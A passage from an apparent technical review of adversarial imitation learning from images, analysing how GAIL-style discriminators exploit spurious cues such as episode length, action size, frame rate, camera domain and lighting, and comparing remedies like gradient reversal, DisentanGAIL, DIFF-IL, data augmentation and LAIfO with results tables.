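| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Raw logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

DAC's 0.26 is about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the original might do better. They conclude that the raw logit is unbiased, but their experiments don't establish this. Finishing quickly is desirable in all five tasks, so none of them would reveal an agent that ends episodes early to escape negative rewards when it should survive.

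The DAC experiments used compact states, not images. With camera images, the obvious absorbing state is a blank frame with a flag, which has no lighting. If the agent's camera were darker than the expert's, every ordinary agent frame would score lower but the absorbing state would not, so the agent could still favor ending the episode.

### How endings leak the answer to a benchmark

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, warns under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful" that variable episode lengths can make evaluations misleading. Task designers usually make episodes end at success or failure, which reveals a lot about the reward. In CartPole the episode ends when the pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when the car reaches the top. An algorithm can solve either task by getting only the reward's sign right, so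 it may score well having learned almost nothing from the demonstrations.

With absorbing states, episode endings still leak information, and every algorithm can exploit the leak equally. The library therefore recommends fixed-length episodes and, by default, raises an error if a user trains GAIL or AIRL without them. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it trains on individual steps and can't use the ending.

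In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated the bias with two tiny tasks. In both, the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or enter a final state. Each step is worth +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third succeeded on the second task and failed on the first. A comparison between GAIL and another method can therefore depend on which implementation of GAIL the researchers use.

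This matters for some of the image results reported earlier, because the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d end the episode when the robot falls. The Hopper score of 2812 from video is well above the roughly 1000 that a constant reward can reach, so the discriminator probably contributed something. It is hard to say how much without a constant-reward run, which is easy to do.

### Demonstrators who decide when to stop

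Giving the agent fixed-length episodes doesn't help if the demonstrations have other lengths. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people controlling a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door and hammer a nail. The person decided when the task was finished, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. In the door task, the person might stop slightly before the door was fully open.

A mismatch like this can make the discriminator more likely to classify successful frames as the agent's. Suppose each demonstration lasts 100 steps and the door is open for the last 5. An agent that opens the door just as quickly and then waits until step 200 has an open door for 105 steps. The door is therefore open in 5% of the expert's frames and 52.5% of the agent's, so the ideal logit on those frames is log(0.05/0.525), or about −2.4. An open door is relevant to the task, but its frequency in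 the data depends on when the episodes end. Actor early stopping would reduce this problem because it ends the agent's episodes soon after success.

Orsini and colleagues also found that giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped when the demonstrations came from a trained program, but hurt when they came from a person. They suspect that the difference in episode length forces the policy to make a similar movement at a different speed, which the actions would reveal. They didn't vary the speed to check, and the human data differed in other ways. For example, people sometimes sat idle before the next move, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed.

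### Action size in *KlaskTron-IL*

Action size is an especially easy cue when the expert and the agent have different limits. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the tabletop-game benchmark, the program that generated the synthetic expert data could command at most 0.2 metres per second along each axis. The GAIL agent's limit was 1.0, and it commanded exactly that speed on 99.65% of steps. Any threshold between the two limits would separate the expert's data from the agent's almost perfectly.

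The discriminator was far less accurate than that (55–60%), and the agent mostly drifted passively towards the centre. In the probe of peg–ball distance, the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09 (D between 0.50 and 0.52), so the reward for staying near the ball was very weak.

*KlaskTron-IL* suggests that the discriminator may have relied on action size but doesn't test this, and these numbers count somewhat against it. The probe used expert transitions, presumably with their small actions left in place, so a discriminator that relied on action size should have given them logits well above zero and been far more accurate. The agent can also control the size of its actions, so if large actions had lowered its reward, it would have had an incentive to make smaller ones, yet its actions stayed at the limit.

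None of this is conclusive, because the freezing rule (a threshold of 75% accuracy on agent data) may have limited what the discriminator learned, and a policy stuck at its action limit may rarely try small actions. Varying action size in the same probe would be an easy check, but retraining with both sides' actions limited to 0.2 would be a better one.

### High accuracy and no progress in TAD

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, report the opposite pattern, in which the discriminator was almost perfectly accurate but the agent didn't improve. Their agent is a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It learns to put an object on a plate by imitating recorded episodes of a stronger model. The discriminator receives measurements of the robot and, in some versions, its actions, but no images. Before this training, the agent succeeded in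 26.2% of test episodes.

| Discriminator input | Policy learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | at most 0.00001 | 0.998 | 25.4% |
| States and actions, weaker training | at most 0.00001 | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| Eight joint positions | 0.000002 | 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Eight joint positions | 0.00005 | not listed | 68.8% |

Zhu and Wang mention actions as a possible reason for the easy separation in the first row, but removing actions didn't raise success. Success rose to 68.8% after they used a much higher learning rate for the policy, with the same discriminator recipe. Nobody tested the state-and-action discriminator at that rate, and several other settings changed between versions, so the study doesn't show how much harm the actions did. It does show that neither high nor moderate discriminator accuracy predicts whether the agent will improve.

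In a longer run with more policy updates, the object was on the plate at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but at the end of only 58.6%. In one episode from an earlier checkpoint, the robot put the object down, grasped it again and took it away. A discriminator given only joint positions from single moments can't penalise this well, because lifting an object takes the robot through much the same poses as lowering it, in reverse. This can't fully explain the drop, since an agent trained directly on the stronger model's action probabilities, without a discriminator, showed a similar one, from 81.6% to 59.4%.

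### What frames, pairs and clips reveal about speed

A single sharp image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, but a collection of images contains some information about speed. If the expert hovers over the block for three seconds and the agent for one, hovering frames are more common in the expert's data, which raises the log-ratio for those frames.

A pair of frames shows movement directly. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) gives its discriminator images four steps apart because a still image doesn't show what the agent's actions are changing. In a single image, a point far from its target could mean a bad policy or an unlucky start. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) similarly uses time-shifted pairs as a substitute for missing actions. But frame pairs also bring back the cue that leaving out the actions was meant to remove, since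 the distance moved between two frames is roughly speed multiplied by time.

Frame rate can create the same cue even when the behaviour is identical. Suppose a hand moves at 10 centimetres per second in both data sets, but the expert is recorded at 30 frames per second and the agent at 20. Over four frames, the hand moves 1.3 centimetres in the expert's data and 2 in the agent's. The agent can match the expert's movement per frame only by moving a third more slowly than the expert did. Resampling both recordings to the same time interval avoids this.

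*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that if the agent's body or surroundings prevent it from reproducing the expert's changes from one step to the next, a powerful discriminator could reach perfect accuracy and give no useful reward. *AMP* (2021), which introduced the motion-capture method described earlier, acknowledges this mismatch between human actors and simulated characters but still reports successful imitation of a wide range of movements. An impossible match therefore doesn't always ruin the reward, perhaps because real discriminators are far from ideal.

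Whether speed is a spurious cue depends on the task. A robot can stack blocks successfully at half the demonstrator's speed, and on block lifting TRAIL outscored the human by being faster. But a hammer moving at half speed may not drive the nail, so hiding speed from the discriminator in a task like hammering would remove something the agent needs to learn.

Longer clips also capture the order, pauses and rhythm of movements. They can show that an object went onto the plate and came off again, but they also reveal more personal habits that the discriminator can use to recognise the demonstrator. No experiment appears to have varied demonstrator speed or frame rate for a discriminator that receives images, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

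The nearest image-based test uses no discriminator. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, compute rewards by comparing the agent's frames with one demonstration video that may contain long pauses or run at another speed. Their method, ORCA, estimates the probability that the agent has passed through the video's frames in the right order, however long each took. If P(t,j) measures how closely the agent's frame at time t resembles video frame j, the estimate C follows the rule

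$$C(t,j)=\max\{\,C(t-1,j),\;C(t,j-1)\,P(t,j)\,\}$$

The first term preserves progress already made, and the second gives credit for frame j only to the extent that the agent has covered the frames before it. On simulated robot-arm tasks with mistimed videos, ORCA achieved an average return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-by-frame method, where 1 is the expert's level. Timing differences can therefore seriously damage rewards computed from images, at least when the reward matches frames one by one. ORCA also gives more reward to an agent that reaches the last frame sooner, which suits assembly work but would encourage rushing through a dance.

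## Experts seen from another viewpoint or in another body: domain-invariance constraints

In most of the experiments so far, the expert and the agent used the same robot in front of the same camera, and the spurious cues were details such as a recoloured gripper or an unused block. Learning from somebody else's video is harder because the camera may be at a different angle, and the robot may have different colours, longer links or an extra joint. These conditions make up the *domain*. When the expert's domain differs from the agent's, almost any part of the image can reveal whether a frame came from the expert or the agent.

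A common remedy is to train the discriminator on features that don't reveal the domain, but these features may also hide the difference between good and bad behaviour.

### The expert label and the domain label

If all the expert data come from one domain and all the agent data from another, the labels "expert" and "expert's domain" apply to exactly the same frames, so a discriminator that recognises the camera angle is as accurate as one that recognises good behaviour. Removing all domain information from the features doesn't help, because this also removes everything that predicts the expert label and leaves the discriminator no better than chance.

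Recordings of unskilled behaviour in the expert's domain break this tie. They fill the upper-left cell of the table.

| | Unskilled behaviour | Skilled behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's domain | Extra recordings, labelled "not expert" | Demonstrations, labelled "expert" |
| Agent's domain | Early agent episodes, labelled "not expert" | Empty at first; training should fill it |

Without the extra recordings, sorting the frames by camera angle gives the same result as sorting them by skill. Once they are added, the discriminator also has to separate skilled from clumsy behaviour filmed by the same camera, which it can't do using the camera angle.

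This doesn't fully remove the shortcut. The rule "skilled, and filmed by the expert's camera" still fits every label, and it gives the agent no credit for succeeding. The methods below therefore also constrain the features to hide the domain, which brings back part of the original problem. Suppose half the frames from the expert's domain show skilled behaviour and none from the agent's domain do. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any rule based on them must select the same share of frames in each. A rule that selects the skilled half of the expert's frames will also wrongly select half of the agent's.

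*Mutual information* measures this conflict. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, and for two equally common domains it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If the expert domain contains only demonstrations and the agent's domain only failures, knowing whether a frame shows skill gives 1 bit about its domain. If half the expert-domain frames are unskilled, this falls to 0.31 bits. It falls to zero if half the agent's frames are also skilled, but is 0.31 bits again if all of them are. Features can therefore preserve skill without revealing anything about the domain only when both domains contain the same share of skilled frames.

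### Third-person imitation with gradient reversal

Stadie and colleagues split the discriminator into a feature extractor F and two classifiers that share its output. The skill classifier R receives features from two frames, four steps apart, and predicts whether the behaviour is expert. The domain classifier Q receives features from one frame and predicts its domain. With c as the expert label, d as the domain label and CE as the cross-entropy loss, training minimises

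$$\sum_t \mathrm{CE}\big(R(F(o_t),F(o_{t+4})),c\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(Q(\mathcal G(F(o_t))),d\big)$$

The function 𝒢 is the *gradient reversal* step. On the forward pass it leaves the features unchanged, so Q learns to recognise the domain as well as it can. On the backward pass it flips the sign of the gradient, so F changes in the direction that makes Q worse. The gradient that reaches F is

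$$\nabla_F L_R-\lambda\,\nabla_F L_Q$$

where L_R and L_Q are the two classifiers' losses. If c and d were always the same label, the two terms would work directly against each other. With λ = 1 and identical classifiers on identical inputs, they would cancel. Stadie and colleagues avoid the coincidence by recording a non-expert as well as an expert in the expert's domain.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks with 50-by-50-pixel images:

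- A point moves to a target. The target's colour and the camera angle differ between the domains, the angle by about 40 degrees.
- A two-joint arm reaches for a target. The camera angle changes by a similar amount, along with the arm's length and the target's colour. The new angle also turns a mostly grey background about 30% black.
- A pendulum has to stay balanced. Only its colour differs.

The agent learned reasonable policies on all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Removing the domain classifier badly hurt performance on every task, while using two frames instead of one helped only slightly. Ordinary GAIL with demonstrations from the agent's own viewpoint did better, as expected. A policy trained from that viewpoint and then moved to the other domain failed. The pendulum episodes had a fixed length even if the pole fell, so a reward for survival can't explain the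 pendulum result.

Stadie and colleagues limited the pendulum task to a colour change because their method failed when they also moved the camera. They attribute the failure to the lack of a target point, which left the domain-invariant features with too little information. This is plausible because in the reaching tasks, the arm touches the target in the image from either angle. A pendulum's image has no such landmark, and its apparent tilt depends on the camera as well as the pole, so features that remove information about the camera angle may also remove information about the tilt.

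Gradient reversal also has a weakness when the domains are very easy to tell apart. Q's gradient fades as its predictions approach certainty, just as the GAIL discriminator's did in the darker-camera example. F then receives almost no gradient for removing the difference between the domains.

### DisentanGAIL: limiting information about the domain

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, argue that the features should be allowed to keep some information about the domain. They give a small example in which an expert and an agent try to reach a target state and stay there. The expert supplies four fifths of the frames that show the target state and two sevenths of the other frames. Whether a frame shows the target therefore gives about 0.2 bits of information about the domain, by the usual formula for mutual information.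 Limiting the features to zero bits of domain information would force them to drop the only variable that shows success.

DisentanGAIL encodes each frame as a feature vector z, with some random noise added, and a classifier takes four consecutive vectors as input. Two constraints limit the information that z carries about the domain. The limit is 0.99 bits on the demonstrations and the agent's episodes, where skill and domain are entangled, and 0.001 bits on recordings of random behaviour from both domains, where neither side is attempting the task. The method doesn't need labels for successes and failures, but it does require running a random policy in the expert's domain, as do TRAIL's random-policy constraining sets.

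To estimate the information, they train another network, T, to distinguish true pairs of features and domain labels from shuffled ones. It uses the bound

$$I(z,d)\ge \mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}[T(z,d)]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(z,d)}\big]$$

If z is unrelated to d, shuffling changes nothing and the best value of the right-hand side is zero. If z reveals d, T can give true pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low ones, which raises the estimate. (With natural logarithms, dividing by log 2 converts the result to bits.)

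This estimate is a lower bound, so if T is poorly trained, the estimate can stay below the upper limit while the features still reveal the domain. Cetin and Celiktutan call this *domain information disguising*. To make it harder, they train two copies of T and use the higher estimate, and they apply spectral normalisation to the classifier. Removing these measures lowered the score on a reaching task from 0.86 to 0.76 when body and appearance both differed. On this scale, random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

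The 0.99-bit limit is also much looser than it seems. By Fano's inequality, which relates information to classification error, a classifier could still identify the domain of all but about one frame in 1,200 within that limit. The pressure is probably stronger in practice, because the penalty still applies below the limit and its weight shrinks only when the estimate falls below half the limit. At half a bit, even the best classifier would misidentify about one frame in nine.

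The tests covered six simulated tasks. The pendulum had one or two links and two colour schemes. The reacher had two or three joints and a camera tilted by 14 degrees. Among the harder tasks, one version of the Hopper had an extra thigh joint, one version of the Half-Cheetah had immobile feet, and the arms that demonstrated pushing and striking were roughly modelled on a human operator's build. The table gives scores for tests that changed both body and appearance.

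| Method | Reacher | Pendulum | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pusher | Striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without random-behaviour data | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fixed-weight domain classifier instead | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| No constraint | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Original third-person imitation | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

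The bottom row exaggerates the advantage of the information limits. Even with no difference between the domains, the original third-person code scored only 0.25 on Reacher, and five times as much practice raised this to 0.68. That code uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which probably explains much of the gap. The third row is a fairer comparison because the domain classifier is used within DisentanGAIL's system. This version still scores lower on every task, though the gap on the pendulum is small relative to the spread between runs.

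DisentanGAIL uses the random-behaviour recordings both for the 0.001-bit constraint and as extra "not expert" examples for the discriminator, which fill the upper-left cell of the earlier table. The second row lacks both uses, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.58 on Reacher doesn't show how much the constraint contributed by itself. The evidence for the loose limit on demonstrations is clearer, because neither the second row nor the fourth uses random-behaviour data, and adding the limit raised the Reacher score from 0.19 to 0.58.

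The scores also somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each is the best average reward so far in training, averaged over five runs. An agent that learned the task and then lost the ability would keep its high score. Nobody could identify that best point in training without a task reward.

### Matching single frames, then sequences

A sequence of images may have no counterpart in the other domain even when every frame in it does. A two-legged walker and a faster four-legged robot can both pass the same point on a track, but over four frames they cover different distances. DIFF-IL, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, therefore matches individual frames as well as sequences.

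A shared encoder turns each frame into 32 numbers, called features, and each domain has its own decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. A decoder can learn its own domain's colours and body shape, so the features only need to store what changes from frame to frame, such as the robot's position. Another loss penalises any change in the features after they pass through the other domain's decoder and back through the encoder. For example, a walker's frame redrawn as the four-legged robot should produce the same 32 numbers.

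The encoder trains against a Wasserstein critic to remove the remaining domain information from its features. The critic is a network that gives features from the two domains different scores. Unlike the classifier in gradient reversal, it doesn't convert its score into a probability, and a penalty keeps its slope close to 1, so the encoder should still receive a useful gradient when the domains are easy to separate. A second critic does the same for sequences of four feature vectors, to remove differences in speed and step size.

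The method uses skilled and random recordings from the expert's domain, and random recordings and the agent's own episodes from the agent's domain. The classifier that recognises expert sequences trains on both domains, but its loss has a weight of 10 in the expert's domain and 0.001 in the agent's. It therefore learns almost entirely from skilled and random behaviour in the same setting, where the domain doesn't distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour. The weighting should also reduce the harm from labelling the agent's successes "not expert".

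However, skilled behaviour is so different from random behaviour that the classifier can give a high score to anything slightly better than random. Kim and colleagues address this with *time labels*. Another classifier learns to give frame t of an expert episode of length H the value

$$y_t=\tfrac12\left(\frac tH+1\right)$$

and every random frame in the expert's domain the value 0. The label rises from about 0.5 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end. If F_s is the sequence classifier's output and F_f the time classifier's, the reward is −log(1 − F_s F_f). Suppose F_s is 0.95 throughout. An early frame with F_f = 0.6 then earns 0.84, and a late one with F_f = 0.95 earns 2.33, so the agent gains by progressing through the task.

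The time labels matter particularly for running, where the true score is forward speed. The sequence critic may help hide that speed, but with a fixed camera, a robot's position in the image shows how far it has run, and the robot is further along in late expert frames.

This also limits what the agent can learn. A Hopper covers little ground, so when a Hopper demonstrates for the four-legged Cheetah, the time classifier's output gets close to 1 midway through the Cheetah's episode, and running further earns little extra reward. Time labels would also reward anything else that changes steadily during the demonstrations, such as daylight moving across a table.

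Kim and colleagues compared DIFF-IL with older methods on 14 pairings of expert and agent. The older methods included D3IL, a 2024 method that encodes domain and behaviour separately. The table gives average returns over five runs for half of the pairings. Higher is better, including for the negative values. The Cheetah and Walker scores depend only on forward speed.

| Expert → agent | DIFF-IL | D3IL | DisentanGAIL | Third-person imitation |
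|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint → three-joint reacher | −2.27 | −3.99 | −10.05 | −10.09 |
| Three-joint → two-joint reacher | −3.33 | −3.16 | −6.43 | −9.71 |
| Double → single pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 27 | 11 |
| Pendulum → pole on a cart | 740 | 529 | 2 | 5 |
| Walker → Cheetah | 4.54 | 2.78 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Hopper → Cheetah | 2.32 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Cheetah → Walker | 2.84 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

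DIFF-IL's advantage is largest when the two bodies differ most. In ablations on two pairings, a version that matched only sequences failed to adapt, and removing either the time labels or the sequence critic gave intermediate results. Giving the frame and sequence critics equal weight worked best.

DisentanGAIL reached 0.95 of the expert's score in its own paper when the pendulums differed only in their number of links, but in Kim and colleagues' tests it scored 27 out of 1000 on a similar change. A bad reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, since they built on DisentanGAIL's published code. But their episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of 50, and they reported returns at the end of training instead of the best so far. Either change could matter a lot. Results on one benchmark evidently predict poorly how these methods will do on another.

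### Cues that a domain classifier can't find

Gradient reversal didn't adequately prevent spurious associations in Żołna and colleagues' manipulation tasks. They report this without figures or an explanation, but there are several likely reasons.

The memorised starting arrangements in the block-lifting experiment aren't a difference between domains, because the expert and the agent had the same simulator, camera and gripper. A domain classifier trained on fresh random behaviour from both would do no better than chance on new frames, so reversing its gradient would not help. Training it on the demonstrations and the agent's episodes would let it detect the memorised arrangements, but its domain labels would again coincide with the expert labels.

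Even if the domain classifier did find the arrangements, gradient reversal could remove too much. The red cube's starting position helps identify a demonstration, just as the blue and green blocks' positions do. Reversal acts on the features, so it would push the feature extractor to discard all three positions, although the reward depends on the red cube. TRAIL avoids this because its penalty acts on the discriminator's output, not on the features.

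Gradient reversal should be better suited to the recoloured gripper, because the colour is a real difference between the domains. But the colour is so easy to detect that the domain classifier's outputs could quickly saturate, and its gradient would then fade as described earlier.

A human operator's habits are even harder to remove. If the operator always lifts with a raised elbow, extra recordings of random behaviour in the expert's domain can't separate this habit from the skill, because they show neither. They may even make the problem worse, since a raised elbow now helps the discriminator distinguish the demonstrations from random motion under the same camera. Separating the two would require recordings in which one appears without the other, such as demonstrations by an operator who keeps the elbow low.

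### Setting the strength of the constraint

A domain-invariance constraint has to be strong enough to remove the cue from the features without also removing information about the task. Stadie and colleagues set this balance with one fixed weight, λ. A low value gave slower learning and features that still revealed the domain, while a high value destroyed information so quickly that the method couldn't recover a useful reward.

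Cetin and Celiktutan set a limit in bits, which is easier to interpret, and let the penalty's weight adjust during training. They also measured the effect of tightening the limit. The table shows scores when both body and appearance differed, and only the limit on demonstrations and agent episodes changed.

| Limit in bits | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
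| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On Reacher, limits from 0.25 to 0.99 bits worked about equally well, and only a limit near zero clearly hurt performance. The pendulum scores suggest a steadier decline, but they varied so much between runs that the intermediate differences could easily be noise. The estimated mutual information between the features and the task's true reward, which training never used, also fell as the limit was lowered. This supports the explanation that tight limits remove task information.

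The 0.01-bit limit did little harm when the domains were identical. Agents still scored 0.92 on Reacher and 0.99 on the pendulum, although by the label argument the features should contain almost nothing about expertise. One reason may be that the limit applies to each frame separately, while the discriminator receives four frames together and can still use motion. The information estimate may also have been too low. And an agent can learn from a reward that carries little information if small differences in the logit consistently favour better behaviour.

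DIFF-IL needs more adjustment. Kim and colleagues chose separate weights for the critics' loss and the encoder's opposing loss for each pairing. The weights ranged from 0.02 to 50 for the critics and from 0.01 to 10 for the encoder. They strengthened the encoder's loss or weakened the critics' when features from the two domains overlapped too little, and did the reverse when the agent's features matched the expert's too closely. A range of settings worked for many pairings, but too high an encoder weight hurt the transfer from a two-joint to a three-joint reacher. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the features aligning so closely that they lost the information needed to recognise the expert.

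Without a task reward, researchers can't choose these settings by comparing scores, but they can inspect the features by pairing each agent frame with the expert frame whose features are closest. Cetin and Celiktutan did this after training. In the pushing and striking tasks, DisentanGAIL paired frames in which the object and the robot's hand were in similar places. With the fixed-weight domain classifier, the object's position often differed between paired frames, which suggests that the features had lost information the task needs. A sensible pairing doesn't prove that the domain is hidden, because the features can match frames by the object's position and still contain a few numbers that identify the camera.

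## Lighting and background changes: data augmentation and contrastive features

In *data augmentation*, the designer chooses which properties of an image to hide, whereas domain-invariance methods learn this from data. The designer changes the chosen properties at random in every training image. Common changes, or *transforms*, include shifts in brightness, contrast and colour, small rotations, crops and added noise. Applying these transforms to both the expert's and the agent's images makes the altered properties poor evidence of whether the expert or the agent is acting.

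### How random brightness weakens a brightness cue

In the earlier example of the darker camera, the cue added −6 to the logit on agent frames. Suppose brightness in each data set follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the agent's average is lower by δ. On an agent frame of average brightness, the cue term is −δ²/(2s²), which is −6 when δ is about 3.5s. A random brightness shift with standard deviation σ widens both curves but leaves the gap between their averages unchanged, so the cue term becomes

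$$-\frac{\delta^2}{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}$$

With σ equal to δ, the cue term is −0.46. An agent whose relevant term rises from 0 to 2 then gains 1.24 in reward under −log(1−D), compared with 0.016 before and 1.43 with no cue. If σ is only a quarter of δ, the cue term is still −3.4, so the designer needs to know roughly how large the difference might be.

The brightness shift changes every pixel by the same amount, so it hides only overall brightness. A dark gripper still looks dark against the table. This may be why augmentation didn't stop the recoloured gripper from hurting GAIL's performance in Żołna and colleagues' block-lifting experiments.

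Augmentation also makes memorisation harder. If a frame's crop, rotation and brightness change each time the network receives it, the network can recognise the frame only by properties that stay the same. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) measured the effect on discriminators for small photographs. Stronger augmentation lowered their accuracy on training images but generally kept it higher on held-out images.

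### Why both classes need the same transforms

Altering only the expert's images or only the agent's gives the discriminator a new cue. If only the expert's images have added noise, the discriminator can label every clean image "agent". *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the same failure in image generation, where the generator learns to produce transformed images if only the real images are transformed. A robot can't add noise to its own camera, so its reward would instead stop varying with its behavior. *Image Augmentations for GAN Training* (2020) found that altering both real and generated images substantially improved the generators.

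The demonstrations or the agent's images can also be altered on their own by accident, for example if the demonstrations were compressed as video and the agent's images come straight from a simulator. When a discriminator receives several frames at once, they all need the same random crop, because otherwise the change of crop looks like movement.

In a GAN the transform must also be differentiable, because the generator's gradients pass through it. GAIL has no such requirement.

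*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a DeepMind study of agents that interact with people in a simulated room, applied two random geometric changes, chosen from rotation, shearing and translation, and a random crop of 10 pixels to the images given to GAIL's discriminator. The paper lists no colour changes, which makes sense when instructions may refer to objects by colour.

### Block lifting with and without augmentation

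Żołna and colleagues randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added Gaussian noise. With several cameras, they also dropped some of the images at random, always keeping at least one. They then turned off all of these augmentations to measure their effect. The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs.

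| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Plain lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with unused blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with unused blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With unused blocks on the table, augmentation alone raised the score from 5 to 30, and TRAIL's constraint on early frames alone raised it from 5 to 10. Together they raised it to 180, so neither was sufficient alone on this task.

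Augmentation alone failed because a crop or rotation moves the blocks, the table and the robot's base together, so the blocks keep their places relative to everything else. The discriminator can still learn to recognise the 100 recorded arrangements, though this is harder.

The failure of the constraint alone is more surprising, since the constraint directly targets those arrangements. A possible explanation is that it uses only 1,000 expert images, ten early frames from each of 100 demonstrations. A large network could memorise these images, give them uninformative scores, and still recognise the arrangements from the eleventh frame onwards. Augmentation makes the images much harder to memorise, so it becomes easier to satisfy the constraint by ignoring the arrangements. Żołna and colleagues don't test this explanation. One check would be to train TRAIL without augmentation and compare its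 predictions on later frames of training and held-out demonstrations.

Without augmentation, TRAIL still worked on plain lifting (the 10-point gain is probably noise), while GAIL with early stopping lost 50 points. Plain GAIL also always did better with augmentation, but usually still failed.

These results show little about lighting, because in both tasks the expert's and agent's images had the same lighting. Augmentation probably helped by preventing memorisation. The results also don't show which transforms mattered, because all of them were turned off at once.

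### The 2021 benchmark

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2021) tested augmentation on ten tasks from three benchmark suites. The GAIL discriminator received images and actions. The researchers augmented only the discriminator's images, because GAIL didn't train reliably when they also augmented the policy's images. The table gives average returns for eight of the tasks, with behavioural cloning for comparison. Return scales differ between suites.

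| Task | GAIL, augmented | GAIL, plain | Cloning, augmented | Cloning, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 449 | 75 | 690 | 617 |
| Finger spin | 868 | 0 | 730 | 940 |
| Reacher | 221 | 89 | 874 | 452 |
| CoinRun | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Fruitbot | −2.4 | −2.6 | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Match regions | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Move to corner | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Move to region | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

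On finger spin, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, augmentation raised GAIL's score from 0 to 868 but lowered behavioural cloning's from 940 to 730. Chen and colleagues suggest that rotating the image harms the cloned policy because the finger's angle determines the best action. The discriminator is less affected, because a rotated expert frame still has the right label.

Augmentation made little difference on CoinRun and Fruitbot, two video games whose levels vary widely in appearance. But GAIL hardly learned either game, scoring −2.4 on Fruitbot against 18.3 for behavioural cloning, so some other problem may have hidden any benefit.

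Chen and colleagues also tried five ways of pretraining the networks to produce useful image features. The improvement over GAIL with augmentation alone was statistically significant in only 8 of 70 comparisons, and three or four would be expected by chance with that many tests. One reason may be that pretraining only sets the starting weights, so the discriminator can still learn a shortcut during its usual training.

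### LAIfO: features that the discriminator doesn't train

In Reed and colleagues' stacking experiments, the discriminator didn't train its own image features. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) uses the same design in its method, LAIfO. An encoder turns the three most recent frames into a feature vector z. The discriminator receives the vectors from two successive time steps, z and z′, and learns to tell the expert's pairs from the agent's.

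The policy and the critic, which estimates future reward, share an encoder, but only the critic's gradient updates it. The aim is features that favour neither side of the adversarial game. As with Reed and colleagues' value-network features, a cue that varies can still enter the features if it affects the reward.

A constant difference in brightness between cameras is less of a problem for the critic, because LAIfO trains it only on the agent's experience, where the brightness is always the same and so can't help predict reward. But the encoder has also never trained on the expert's brighter images, so it may turn them into quite different features by accident.

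Giammarino and colleagues prove a bound that supports imitating in feature space. Let J_E and J_A be the expert's and agent's expected discounted returns, for a task reward that depends on successive states and never exceeds R_max in size. Then

$$|J_E-J_A|\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(p_E(z,z'),p_A(z,z')\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The proof assumes that the features keep all the information in the frames about the true state, and that expert and agent share the same environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can't differ by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.5. If lighting separates the features completely, TV stays at 1 whatever the agent does.

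LAIfO's tests covered 13 simulated control tasks with no visual mismatch. Its final scores were broadly similar to those of PatchAIL, whose discriminator works directly on pixels, but it needed less computing time. On a walking task, for example, LAIfO reached three quarters of the expert's score in 15% of the time PatchAIL took.

Removing LAIfO's random crops lowered the average score on each of the eight tasks tested, from 618 to 198 on a running task and from 967 to 929 on catching a ball in a cup. These numbers don't isolate the effect on the discriminator, because the critic and the policy also used the cropped images, and cropping often helps ordinary reinforcement learning from pixels.

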